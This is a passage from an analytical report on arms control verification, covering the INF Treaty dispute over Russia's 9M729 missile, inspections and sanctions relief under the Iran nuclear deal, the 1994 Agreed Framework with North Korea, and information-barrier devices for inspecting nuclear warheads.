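Russia accused the United States of three violations. On two of them, the two sides agreed on the facts but disagreed about what the treaty meant. The United States flew missiles of the banned range as targets for its missile defences and armed some of its drones. Washington replied that the treaty allowed such targets, and that a drone that returns to base is not a missile.

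The third accusation was about the Mk-41 launcher. American warships use it to fire several kinds of missile, including defensive interceptors and the Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile. The United States installed Mk-41 launchers on land in Romania, at a missile defence site that became operational in 2016, and planned another site in Poland. Russia argued that because the launcher could fire Tomahawks at sea, it could also fire them on land, where the treaty banned them.

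The United States replied with a legal argument and a technical one. The legal argument was that the treaty covered launchers for ground-launched cruise missiles, and the United States had never tested this launcher with one. The Congressional Research Service calls the treaty's definitions somewhat circular, since a missile counts as ground-launched once a ground launcher has fired it, and a launcher counts once it has fired such a missile. But it concludes that Russia's reading does not fit the text.

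The State Department said the land version shared some structural parts with the naval one but lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment needed to launch a Tomahawk.

An outside observer could not check this by looking at the launcher, because the relevant parts were inside cabinets and computers. Even a visitor who opened every tube and found only interceptors would not learn what the tubes could fire after a software change. Earlier arms control agreements had often required lookalike weapons to have visible differences tied to what each could do, but the INF Treaty did not. Topychkanov and his colleagues mention proposals to alter the launcher so that it could not physically hold an offensive missile. An inspector could have checked such a change, much as Russian inspectors could check a disabled Trident tube.

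In both disputes, the accused government knew its own equipment well and the accuser did not. The Americans seem to have had much better intelligence about the Russian missile than the Russians had about the American launcher. Russia's accusation relied mostly on the known abilities of the launcher's naval version and on the treaty's wording.

### The offers of January 2019

President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. On 15 January 2019, US and Russian officials met in Geneva. According to press reports, Russia offered to display the 9M729 and show that it could not reach a banned range. In return, it wanted the United States to show that the launchers in Romania could not be converted to fire cruise missiles.

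The United States rejected the exchange and said that Russia had to destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting infrastructure. Thompson argued that Washington could be sure of Russian compliance only if it verified the missile's destruction. She had a point, since an inspector can watch a missile being cut up but cannot tell its range by looking at it. But if Russia was telling the truth, the demand would require it to scrap a legal weapon to prove it.

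On 23 January Russia went ahead with a display for foreign military attachés and journalists, but officials from the United States and other NATO countries stayed away. The visitors saw a launcher and a separate missile container. SIPRI notes that it was unclear whether either held a 9M729.

The Russian general in charge, quoted by the defence publisher Janes, said the new missile had the same engine and fuel load as an older one, the 9M728. The new missile's container was 53 centimetres longer to make room for a more powerful warhead and better guidance. The heavier warhead supposedly cut the maximum range to 480 kilometres, 10 kilometres less than the older missile's.

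Visitors could not check any of this from outside the container. CSIS's *9M729 (SSC-8)*, a missile profile by a Washington research institute, lists a diameter of 51 centimetres and a range of 2,500 kilometres. If the missile itself was longer by the same 53 centimetres, the extra section would have a volume of about 110 litres, and a visitor could not tell whether it held a warhead or fuel. The comparison with the older missile did not help much either, because Russia had tested that one to 360 kilometres but some outside analysts thought it could fly several times as far.

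Thompson compared judging the missile's range from the display to judging how far a car can go by looking at it. According to Defense Daily, watching a launch would not have satisfied her either, because Russia would choose the missile and the fuel. A long-range missile with a half-filled tank would not have flown its full range.

A better demonstration was possible, at least in principle. A year earlier, Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, had proposed in *Russia Denies it Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It* (2018) that American technical experts examine the missile, including the size of its fuel tank, under rules that protected unrelated secrets. He also suggested letting Russian experts open some of the launchers in Romania and Poland. He cited the joint nuclear test measurement of 1988 as a precedent.

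Measuring the fuel tank made sense because, with the same engine and speed, a missile that can fly 2,500 kilometres needs at least five times as much fuel as one that can fly 480. Even a crude measurement should reveal the difference. The inspectors would have had to choose a missile at random from a deployed unit, as inspectors did under New START, to guard against being shown one built specially for display. They would also have had to open it, which Russia might have resisted even if the missile was legal.

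The idea was probably no longer politically viable by January 2019. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that Ryabkov, at the briefing before the display, said the United States had told Russia its decision to leave was final. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

### Debris in a Ukrainian village

After the treaty ended, Putin promised not to deploy missiles of the formerly banned range in any region where the United States had not done so. In October 2020 he also offered mutual checks. Russia would inspect the American missile defence sites in Europe, and NATO would inspect Russian bases in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, to confirm that no 9M729s were there (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *Russia Expands Proposal for Moratorium on INF-Range Missiles*).

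Under this offer, inspectors would have checked where the missile was, which is easier than checking how far it could fly. But an inspection of Kaliningrad would not have covered the roughly 100 missiles that the United States believed Russia had already deployed elsewhere within reach of NATO countries. Russia could also have moved mobile missiles into Kaliningrad after the inspectors left. The American envoy for arms control called the offer "a non-starter". The United States was more willing to discuss limits on such missiles in January 2022, but it broke off the talks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine the next month.

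Russia ended its moratorium on 4 August 2025, saying that American deployments had removed the reason for it. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, explains that one of the systems Russia cited, the US Army's Typhon, uses a version of the Mk-41 to launch Tomahawks from land. This supports Russia's claim that the basic launcher could launch them from land with the right equipment, but it does not show that the launchers in Romania had that equipment.

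Evidence about Russia's 9M729 missile came from the war in Ukraine. *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (Reuters, 2025) cites a Ukrainian official who said Russia had fired it at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025 and twice in 2022. A military source said a missile fired on 5 October had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, two and a half times the maximum range Russia had claimed.

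Reuters also reviewed pictures of debris from an attack that day on Lapaiivka, a village more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory. Two fragments were marked 9M729. Jeffrey Lewis, an American missile specialist, found the engine and other parts consistent with what he expected of the missile.

A party to the war reported the flight distance, and Russia could have improved the missile since 2019. But the simplest explanation is that the Americans were right about its range. Outsiders could examine the wreckage, unlike the intelligence behind the original accusation, without exposing anyone's source.

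### The disclosure dilemma

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson weigh two effects of publishing proof of a violation. The incrimination benefit is what the accuser gains, such as support from other countries for sanctions. The adaptation cost is the harm to the accuser when the target learns of an intelligence source and evades it. When both are substantial, the accuser faces a disclosure dilemma. After the United States published evidence of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the CIA concluded that the disclosures had damaged its ability to collect intelligence.

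Carnegie and Carson point out that if the accuser removes the sensitive details, other governments have too little to check the claim with, and they know that the accuser has an interest in the outcome. Sharing the details only with close allies is safer but persuades fewer countries.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that full publication would bring the accuser a benefit of 6 and a harm of 10, so it stays silent. Removing the details might reduce the harm to 2 but also the benefit to 1, so the accuser would still stay silent. If it could show everything to an international body that published only its conclusion, the benefit might be 5 and the harm 3, which would make disclosure worthwhile.

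The body would need to keep secrets well and be known for impartial technical judgement. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) tests the idea on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. It finds that when the agency got better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more with it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) also describes such sharing as critical to verification, though risky for the agencies on both sides.

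The INF Treaty had no independent body to examine either side's evidence. Its Special Verification Commission was a meeting of the parties, and its sessions in 2016 and 2017 settled nothing. An outside body might have reassured NATO governments earlier, but Russia would probably have rejected a verdict based on American intelligence it could not see, particularly since a government can choose which secrets to share and so influence which countries are scrutinized.

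Washington may have had reasons for waiting besides protecting sources. Some American senators suspected that the Obama administration had kept quiet to avoid disturbing the Senate's debate on New START. Another possible reason comes from *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, in which Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations can weaken a set of rules by showing that cheating is more common than governments had thought, or by making cheating look more threatening. The time needed to link the two kinds of test could also account for much of the delay.

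### If the violation was deliberate

If Russia knew that its missile broke the treaty, it could learn nothing new about the missile's range from American evidence. The evidence could still have put pressure on Moscow by convincing other governments.

Russia had motives. Its defence minister told his American counterpart in 2007 that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so it could deploy such missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. Frank Rose, a former American arms control official, added in testimony to Congress (*Statement of The Honorable Frank A. Rose*, 2017) that mobile missiles are hard to find and destroy, and that the Russian army may have wanted a weapon like those the navy and air force were getting. Coats believed that Russia had designed the tests to hide the missile's purpose.

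Mizin doubted that the violation was deliberate and thought Russia was more likely engaged in brinkmanship, perhaps to make the United States more flexible about missile defence. Knowingly building a banned missile as a bargaining chip would still be a deliberate violation, but Moscow might then have given it up in exchange for changes to the launchers in Romania and Poland. Such a deal would have depended more on concessions than on proof.

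Russia changed its account several times in response to American disclosures, which suggests that exposure had some effect, but it never gave up the missile. In December 2015 Gottemoeller told Congress that Russia had not deployed the missile because doing so would confirm the violation to the world. A year later Russia deployed it. When the United States published the missile's name, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but disputed its range. After NATO endorsed the American finding and Washington threatened to leave the treaty, Russia offered to put the missile on display.

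Stronger proof might have done more before the deployment in December 2016, when Russia had less to give up and European governments had not yet united behind the American finding. Trump had already announced the withdrawal by the time those governments united. He cited Russia's violation and China's growing force of intermediate-range missiles. China had never joined the treaty, so he would still have had the second reason even if Russia had fully admitted its violation.

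## The Iran nuclear deal: inspected centrifuges and uninspected sanctions relief

In the INF dispute, each government accused the other of breaking the same ban, but the parties to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had different obligations. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, which inspectors could measure. The other parties lifted sanctions. Iran expected this to bring trade and investment, but nobody was responsible for measuring whether it did.

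Iran reached the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It took effect in January 2016. Most of it concerned enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges do this by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and weapons designers want about 90%.

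### What the inspectors could count

| Subject | Iran's limit | How the IAEA checked it | Length of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% uranium-235 | Monitors on the pipes at the Natanz plant, and samples | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium gas, or the equivalent | Weighing, sampling and seals | 15 years |
| Centrifuges | 6,104 installed, down from about 19,000, with 5,060 of them enriching | Daily access, cameras, and seals on machines in storage | 10 years |

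The pipe monitors measured the gas pressure and the gamma rays from uranium-235, which together give the enrichment level. They ran continuously, and inspectors did not have to study the centrifuges' design. Iran also removed the core of a reactor at Arak that could have made plutonium, and filled the core with concrete.

Together, the limits left Iran's permitted stockpile too small for a bomb. Uranium makes up about 68% of the weight of the gas, so 300 kg of gas holds about 203 kg of uranium. At 3.67%, that contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA uses 25 kg as its rough figure for one bomb, so Iran would have had to enrich a lot of fresh uranium in inspected plants before it had enough. The Obama administration estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need from two or three months to at least a year, which was the time available for a response.

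Secret enrichment plants were harder to police than declared ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency therefore tracked uranium from the mines onward and watched Iran make the main moving parts of its centrifuges, so a secret plant would have needed secret supplies of both. If the agency wanted to visit an undeclared site and Iran objected, a commission of the parties could order access by five votes out of eight, and the United States, its three European allies and the European Union held five. The process could take 24 days. Critics said this gave Iran time to clean up a site. Defenders answered that traces of uranium are very hard to remove, which is true, though an explosives test without uranium would leave much less evidence.

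Until the United States withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018, the agency reported that Iran was within the main limits. Twice, Iran's stock of heavy water, which some reactors use, exceeded the 130-tonne limit by less than a tonne, and Iran shipped the surplus abroad. The day after the withdrawal, the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, said that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments.

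Amano's finding did not mean that Iran had told the agency everything about its past. In April 2018 Israel had displayed documents stolen from a Tehran archive, most of them about weapons work before 2004. In June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully on undeclared nuclear material and activities at several places.

### Who checked the sanctions relief?

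Iran could easily check the legal part of the sanctions relief. The European Union published the repeal of its oil embargo, and most Iranian banks regained access to SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. The United States suspended its secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for dealing with Iran. It kept its ban on most trade by American companies, along with sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights.

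The United States also promised to try in good faith to prevent interference with the benefits Iran was due. Iran could complain to the commission of the parties, which had a working group on sanctions. But the group had no inspectors and no agreed figure for how much trade was enough, and its members included the governments Iran might complain about.

Iran's oil exports roughly doubled within about a year, and its economy grew by more than 12% in the year to March 2017. Banking did not recover in the same way. In April 2016 the governor of Iran's central bank, Valiollah Seif, said the country had gained "almost nothing" from the deal.

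Banks had several reasons to stay away from Iran that did not depend on American bad faith. Large dollar payments normally pass through American banks, which still could not handle most Iranian business. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas had agreed to pay almost $9 billion for breaking American sanctions on Iran and other countries. The Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces that remained under sanctions, owned businesses through front companies, so a bank could not always tell who its customer was. Iran also had weak controls on money laundering, and a future American president could bring the sanctions back.

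In May 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London and encouraged them to do legitimate business with Iran. Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer, who had previously run the US Treasury's sanctions policy, replied in a newspaper article that the bank had no intention of taking on new Iranian business. He objected that the US government was urging foreign banks to do business that American banks still could not do.

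Iran could count failed payments but could not tell why they failed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of large banks would refuse Iranian business if the United States were sincere about sanctions relief, and 95% would refuse if it were privately discouraging them. Someone who initially thought sincerity and bad faith equally likely would put the chance of bad faith at only 51% after one refusal. A hundred refusals would not add much, because the banks' lawyers were all reading the same American rules and would tend to reach the same conclusion.

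Iran got very few aircraft under the deal, even though the Obama administration did what the deal required of it on aircraft sales. Western airliners contain American parts, so Iran needed American licences to buy them, and the administration granted some. Iran Air ordered 100 Airbus jets in December 2016 and had received three when the United States left the deal. Paying for the rest would have taken years and required lenders willing to risk a change in American policy.

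The evidence became less ambiguous under President Trump. In July 2017 the White House said he had urged other leaders at a summit to stop doing business with Iran, which Iran's foreign minister called a violation. The White House statement was good evidence of Trump's intentions, but it came too late to explain why the banks had been cautious in 2016.

### Objections no inspector could settle

An American law required the president to certify regularly that Iran was complying and that the suspension of sanctions was "appropriate and proportionate" to the steps Iran had taken. In October 2017, Trump refused to certify the second point. Inspectors could verify that Iran had 13,000 fewer centrifuges, but whether that justified restoring its oil revenue was a political judgment.

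Trump also complained that the deal did not limit Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region, and that its main limits expired. The deal's supporters replied that they had left out missiles and regional conduct on purpose, to get an agreement on the nuclear program, which they considered more dangerous. A UN resolution called on Iran not to work on missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons, but its wording was weak, and Iran said it had no such missiles.

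The complaint about expiry was more relevant to verification. Once the limits expired, Iran could install more centrifuges without breaking the rules. That would shorten the time it needed for a bomb and leave other governments less time to react to what the inspectors found. The critics had identified a real weakness, although inspections under other agreements would have continued and a limit of 10 or 15 years was better than none.

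Even a sceptical study written that spring, *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), did not claim that Iran had broken the deal. It listed Russian, Syrian and North Korean noncompliance among Washington's concerns, but only "the danger" of noncompliance by Iran.

### Europe's channel and Iran's steps

The United States had restored its sanctions, in stages, by November 2018. In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX to let trade continue without moving money between Europe and Iran. A European importer of Iranian pistachios, for example, would pay a European exporter of medicine. In Iran, the buyer of the medicine would pay the pistachio grower.

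INSTEX could work only while trade in the two directions roughly balanced. Europe had mainly bought oil from Iran, and European refiners stopped buying it because they feared American sanctions. INSTEX completed a single transaction, for medical goods, in March 2020. Its owners closed it three years later, blaming Iran for blocking further deals. Iran had long complained that Europe would not put oil money into the scheme. Both sides could count the transactions, but they again disagreed about the cause of the failure.

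Iran stayed within the limits for a year after the US withdrawal. In July 2019 it exceeded the limit on its enriched uranium stock and then the 3.67% enrichment limit. It resumed enrichment at its underground Fordow plant that November, and in January 2020 it said it would no longer observe any limit on centrifuges. It called these steps reversible and cited a clause that let a party stop meeting its commitments if others failed to meet theirs. Inspectors were still in Iran, so they could measure the breaches as precisely as they had measured compliance.

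In February 2021, Iran ended many of the deal's extra checks. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) dates inspectors' loss of access to centrifuge workshops to that month. In April, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%.

Talks on restoring the deal opened in Vienna that spring. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had already said that the United States must lift sanctions in practice and that Iran would verify this before returning to its own commitments. In December 2021 the foreign minister described a practical test, in which Iran would sell its oil freely and receive the money in its bank accounts. This was a serious attempt to verify sanctions relief, but a sincere American government could have failed the test if banks were still afraid to do business with Iran. President Biden also could not bind his successor to keep the sanctions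 lifted. The talks broke down in 2022, partly over other matters, including the agency's questions about undeclared uranium.

### After the strikes

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined on 22 June. The International Atomic Energy Agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. In September it agreed with Iran in Cairo on how inspections would resume.

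Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile triggered snapback, a procedure in the 2015 deal that would automatically restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Six earlier resolutions came back into force at the end of September, including a demand that Iran stop all enrichment. Iran, Russia and China disputed the legality of this. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, calls the restored provisions "a clear, legal and operational reality". Iran had no comparable way to restore its lost trade, so its remedy was to stop complying with the deal.

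The IAEA (2025) reported in November that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites that autumn but not to the bombed ones. Iran ended the Cairo agreement after the agency's board passed a resolution against the country. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that, according to the agency, Iran had taken no steps to implement the agreement.

In February 2026 Iran and the United States held indirect talks, and the agency's current director general, Rafael Grossi, attended two sessions to advise on verification. Iran was considering sending half of its highly enriched uranium abroad and diluting the rest, according to Geo News' *Trump curiosity, Araqchi defiance shape Thursday's US-Iran nuclear talks narrative*. The two sides still disagreed about which sanctions the United States would lift and how. Trump also wanted Iran to stop all enrichment and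 cut back its missiles and its support for armed groups, according to KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026). The mediator announced significant progress on 26 February, and two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing Khamenei.

Since then Iran has let the agency inspect only the Bushehr power plant, in June and September 2026. Iran's stated reason is the threat of further attack. In a letter to the agency, it also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked for guarantees that nobody would misuse what inspectors learned (Los Angeles Times, *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)). A deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, suggested that the request to see the bombed sites was probably meant to find out how well the American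 weapons had worked (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026)).

Iran's security objection to inspections has some merit, because an accurate account of the damage would help anyone planning another strike, and the IAEA circulates its reports to governments that include the United States. But refusing inspections also hides Iran's uranium, and outsiders cannot tell from the refusal alone whether Iran wants to protect its sites, conceal the uranium, or both.

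### The missing uranium

The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the first strikes began, and it had verified all but 8 kg of that. At 60%, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. Using the agency's figure of 25 kg per bomb, that is enough for the ten or so bombs that Grossi has mentioned, if Iran enriched the material further. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but by December 2026 the agency had not checked this stock for almost 18 months.

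Satellite pictures from 9 June 2025 are the best clue to the location of Iran's highly enriched uranium. They show trucks carrying 18 blue containers into a tunnel at Isfahan. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, believes more than 200 kg is there but cannot say whether the agency's seals are intact, according to the Vietnamese news report *Kho uranium làm giàu cao của Iran ở đâu* (CafeF). The rest may be at Natanz, Fordow or somewhere else.

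In June 2026 American intelligence sources told CNN that Iran was collapsing tunnels and mining their entrances. *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) relays their view that this could help Iran claim it cannot reach the uranium. It would also slow a commando raid or an inspection. The agency had already told Iran in February that satellite images showed regular traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, and it mentioned the traffic again in its November report. *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) infers that the agency fears Iran could be moving some of the uranium to a new enrichment plant nearby. Iran told the agency about that plant in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel attacked, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

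Centrifuges are even harder to account for. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports an American research institute's estimate that the strikes of June 2025 knocked out nearly 22,000 of them. But the agency had not seen the workshops since February 2021, so it does not know how many machines Iran had in storage. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged plants. Satellites can spot a new roof on a bombed hall much more easily than centrifuges in a tunnel.

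CIA director John Ratcliffe is more confident. "We know exactly what they're doing," he said of Iran's nuclear and other weapons-related work on 5 December, according to The Times of Israel's *CIA chief*. He may be right, but outsiders again cannot examine the evidence, and the IAEA cannot use it to complete its accounting of Iran's nuclear material.

### No new bargain yet

A ceasefire stopped the fighting in April 2026. On 18 June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war. It gave them 60 days to agree on Iran's nuclear programme and the removal of sanctions. They missed the 17 August deadline (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026). In September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

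On 12 November Trump wrote that the United States did not need a deal, and he has put off a decision on further action until January. Meanwhile, the United States is blockading Iranian ports, and the Treasury says it has sanctioned more than 1,700 Iran-related targets since February 2025 (IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January, Says 'Don't Feel Sorry'*). Iran would want the sanctions on each target removed, and a bank would have to check each one. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in early December that the United States could earn Iran's trust by meeting seven demands or by taking smaller steps that would allow technical talks.

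### The Agreed Framework of 1994

An earlier American deal, the Agreed Framework of October 1994, also exchanged unlike things, but the goods were much easier to count. North Korea froze a small reactor at Yongbyon, a plant for extracting plutonium, and construction of two larger reactors. In return, an American-led consortium would supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and build two reactors less suited to weapons work, with a target date of 2003.

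IAEA inspectors lived near the site and monitored the freeze with seals and cameras, and the Americans arranged for meters at North Korean power plants to see where the delivered oil went. North Korea could measure the oil as it arrived and look at the building site, so it could prove that deliveries were often late and that the builders did not pour the first reactor's concrete until August 2002. It could not show whether bad faith or a reluctant Congress caused the delays.

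The freeze covered plutonium. By the summer of 2002, American intelligence had concluded that North Korea was also secretly working on uranium enrichment, which the inspectors at Yongbyon could not see. The Framework's text did not mention enrichment, but it committed North Korea to carry out an earlier agreement with South Korea that banned it. An American envoy raised the matter in Pyongyang that October and reported that North Korean officials had admitted to the enrichment work. North Korea later denied making the admission. The consortium stopped the oil shipments, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

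American officials later said they were sure that North Korea had bought enrichment equipment but less sure how far its programme had progressed. In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a hall that appeared to hold 2,000 centrifuges. This confirmed the suspicion that it had an enrichment programme, but not how large the programme had been in 2002.

### Would better verification have saved them?

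Politics explains the American withdrawal in 2018 better than verification does. Trump withdrew because he objected to the deal's terms, even though inspectors were reporting that Iran had met them, and a perfect record of Iran's bank transfers would not have changed his mind about its missiles. Similarly, some officials in the Bush administration already wanted to end the Agreed Framework with North Korea when they received the intelligence about its enrichment program. John Bolton, then at the State Department, later wrote that this intelligence was "the hammer I had been looking for". He was Trump's national security adviser when the United States left the Iran deal.

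Koch and colleagues examined North Korea and three other cases of cheating, and concluded that differences in stakes and resolve may matter most. They argue that North Korea cared more about its weapons than the United States cared about stopping them. They acknowledge that they chose only cases in which someone broke an agreement, so their study cannot show how often parties comply despite unequal stakes. They also look for the cheater on only one side. That approach fits North Korea better than it fits the Iran deal, which the United States left in 2018.

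Iran complied for more than two years while its banking relief fell short, and for another year after the United States left. This is the strongest evidence against blaming one-sided verification. Disappointment over trade made the deal harder to defend in Tehran but did not lead Iran to break the limits.

One-sided verification did more damage when the parties tried to repair the deal. In 2021 the United States could specify what it wanted from Iran in kilograms and centrifuges, and inspectors could confirm within weeks whether Iran had complied. Iran wanted normal trade, which Washington could permit but could not guarantee, and the only test Iran could think of depended on banks that were afraid to do business with it. Since 2025 the inspections have also become part of the bargaining, because Iran now treats access to the bombed sites as a concession and expects something in return.

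Sanctions relief would be easier to measure if it came in a form both sides can count, such as tons of oil or money in an account. The parties to an AI agreement could similarly count exported chips. In September 2023 the United States let $6 billion of Iranian oil money move from South Korea to accounts in Qatar, where Iran could spend it on food and medicine. The United States and Iran both knew the exact amount. But the next month, after Hamas attacked Israel, American and Qatari officials agreed not to let Iran use the money for the time being.

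## Warhead inspection: equipment that both host and inspector must trust

New START inspectors who counted covered objects on a missile assumed that the objects were warheads. This was reasonable because dummies would use up a country's quota and weaken its forces. A treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads would reverse the incentive, since a country could hand over a dummy and hide the real weapon.

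Inspectors could catch such a swap by opening the object, but they would then see the design, which the host wants to hide from its rival. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the recognised nuclear powers from helping other states make nuclear weapons, so they could not lawfully show a design to international inspectors.

Inspectors can examine a warhead without opening it by measuring the gamma rays and neutrons that plutonium and highly enriched uranium give off, which pass through the wall of a container. But according to *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001), American, Russian and IAEA experts examined every measuring method they could think of in the late 1990s and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. A device therefore has to take the measurements and show the inspector only part of the result.

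### Who handles the device last?

Such a device must pass two tests. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, calls them certification and authentication. The host certifies the device by confirming that it leaks no secrets, and the inspector authenticates it by confirming that it works as designed and gives genuine readings.

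Each party wants to test the inspection device alone and to be the last to handle it. If the inspector builds the device and brings it to the site, the host will want to take it apart in private to look for hidden recorders, and could alter it while doing so. The inspector will then want to check it again, after which the host will have to certify it again.

According to Mayhew's *Verification Is Possible* (2021), the United States or Russia would have examined the IAEA's equipment using undisclosed methods. If either country found the equipment unacceptable, it might have refused to say why, or even to give the equipment back. Building the device in the host country avoids that problem, but the inspector then has to trust a machine that the host made and keeps.

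### Inside an information barrier

The usual answer is an information barrier, a combination of shielding, electronics and procedures that lets a device measure secret properties but display only a yes or a no. The Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA began in 1996, produced the most fully documented design. The initiative was meant to put plutonium from weapons programmes under permanent IAEA monitoring, including plutonium still in the shape of weapon parts. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) explains how the device, called AVNG, would work.

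The host places a sealed container in a shielded chamber. One detector records gamma-ray energies, which show whether plutonium is present and in what mix of isotopes. Another counts neutrons that arrive in bursts, as they do when atoms split. Together, the two measurements give the plutonium's mass.

A simple computer with no hard drive does the calculation, keeping the secret data in memory that is erased when the power fails. It then checks the results against three agreed criteria: plutonium is present, it contains less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239 (which indicates weapons-grade material), and its mass is above a set figure. A green or red light outside the barrier shows the result for each. If anyone opens the system during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power, which erases the data.

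Engineers call these properties attributes. The alternative is a template, a stored measurement of a reference warhead that the computer compares with each new item. A template is harder to cheat, but it is itself secret, and it is useless unless the reference was a real warhead. Attributes avoid both problems, but Glaser and his co-authors point out that once the thresholds are fixed, the host knows exactly which forms of cheating will pass. With a threshold of 2 kg, for example, a host could remove almost 1.5 kg from an item that held 3.5 kg and still get three green lights.

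The inspector also needs some reason to trust the lights. The designers gave the AVNG an open mode, which displays all the data, for measuring plutonium samples that are not secret. This is useful only if the device behaves the same way when the display is off, so they used two computers. The control computer registers whether an item is secret, but it cannot pass any information to the computer that does the measuring. If the wiring matched the drawings, a program designed to give false results only for secret items would receive no signal that one was present. It might still recognise the test samples by their radiation, so the choice of samples matters too.

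### The demonstration at Sarov

The Trilateral Initiative ended in September 2002, when the American and Russian governments declared its work complete. Their weapons laboratories carried on without the IAEA, and in June 2009 a Russian laboratory at Sarov demonstrated a finished AVNG to American observers. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, in *AVNG System Demonstration*, list the samples. With a mass threshold of 2 kg, the correct lights for the plutonium samples measured were these:

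| Sample | Plutonium present | Weapons-grade | More than 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg, isotope ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg, isotope ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Red |
| 1 kg, isotope ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |

The device got all of them right. It also handled a container of other radioactive materials correctly, and it shut down when the operators opened a door or cut the power. The laboratories had made another sample at both thresholds, 2 kg and a ratio of 0.10, which would have been the hardest test. Kondratov and colleagues do not list it among the demonstration measurements.

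The Americans never entered the room where the Russians took measurements. They sat in a conference room with a telephone, and each afternoon they watched a video of that morning's work. To check that the video was not an old recording, they handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them on the screen. They also telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave. More usefully, they chose which sample the Russians would measure next and asked for a calibration with an empty container, which failed, as it should have.

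*AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues) says that such steps add layers of confidence but not certainty. That seems right, because the demonstration showed that the device worked when both sides wanted it to, which is easier than showing that the Americans would have caught a rigged one. The American team had followed the design for years and seen the drawings and test results, whereas IAEA inspectors would have had to authenticate the device for themselves. Shea had called authentication the agency's most challenging task.

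Mayhew blames the end of the Trilateral Initiative mainly on a loss of political interest. When it stopped, the parties had not settled authentication, the cost (one unofficial estimate was $10 million a year) or how to guarantee that the plutonium would never go back into weapons. They had also developed the method only for plutonium, not uranium. Mayhew thinks they could probably have resolved the first three problems with more time. The Sarov device is evidence that he is right about the engineering, but it came seven years after the governments had lost interest. The main lesson he draws from this mismatch is that technical work has to continue while political interest is low if a method is to be ready when governments want one.

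### Britain and Norway

Britain and Norway started with a simpler device in 2007, the first time a country with nuclear weapons and one without them had worked together on this problem. They jointly designed an information barrier, and each built one. Their report, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), describes a germanium detector attached to a battery-powered box of ordinary commercial parts. The box showed a green or red light and then deleted its data.

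Britain and Norway tried it in June 2009 at a mock dismantlement plant in Norway. They swapped roles to avoid any risk of spreading secrets. The Norwegians played "Torland", which was dismantling a nuclear bomb, and the British played inspectors from "Luvania". The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. Both boxes worked. However, the host supplied all the equipment the inspectors used inside the plant, and neither side tried to authenticate it.

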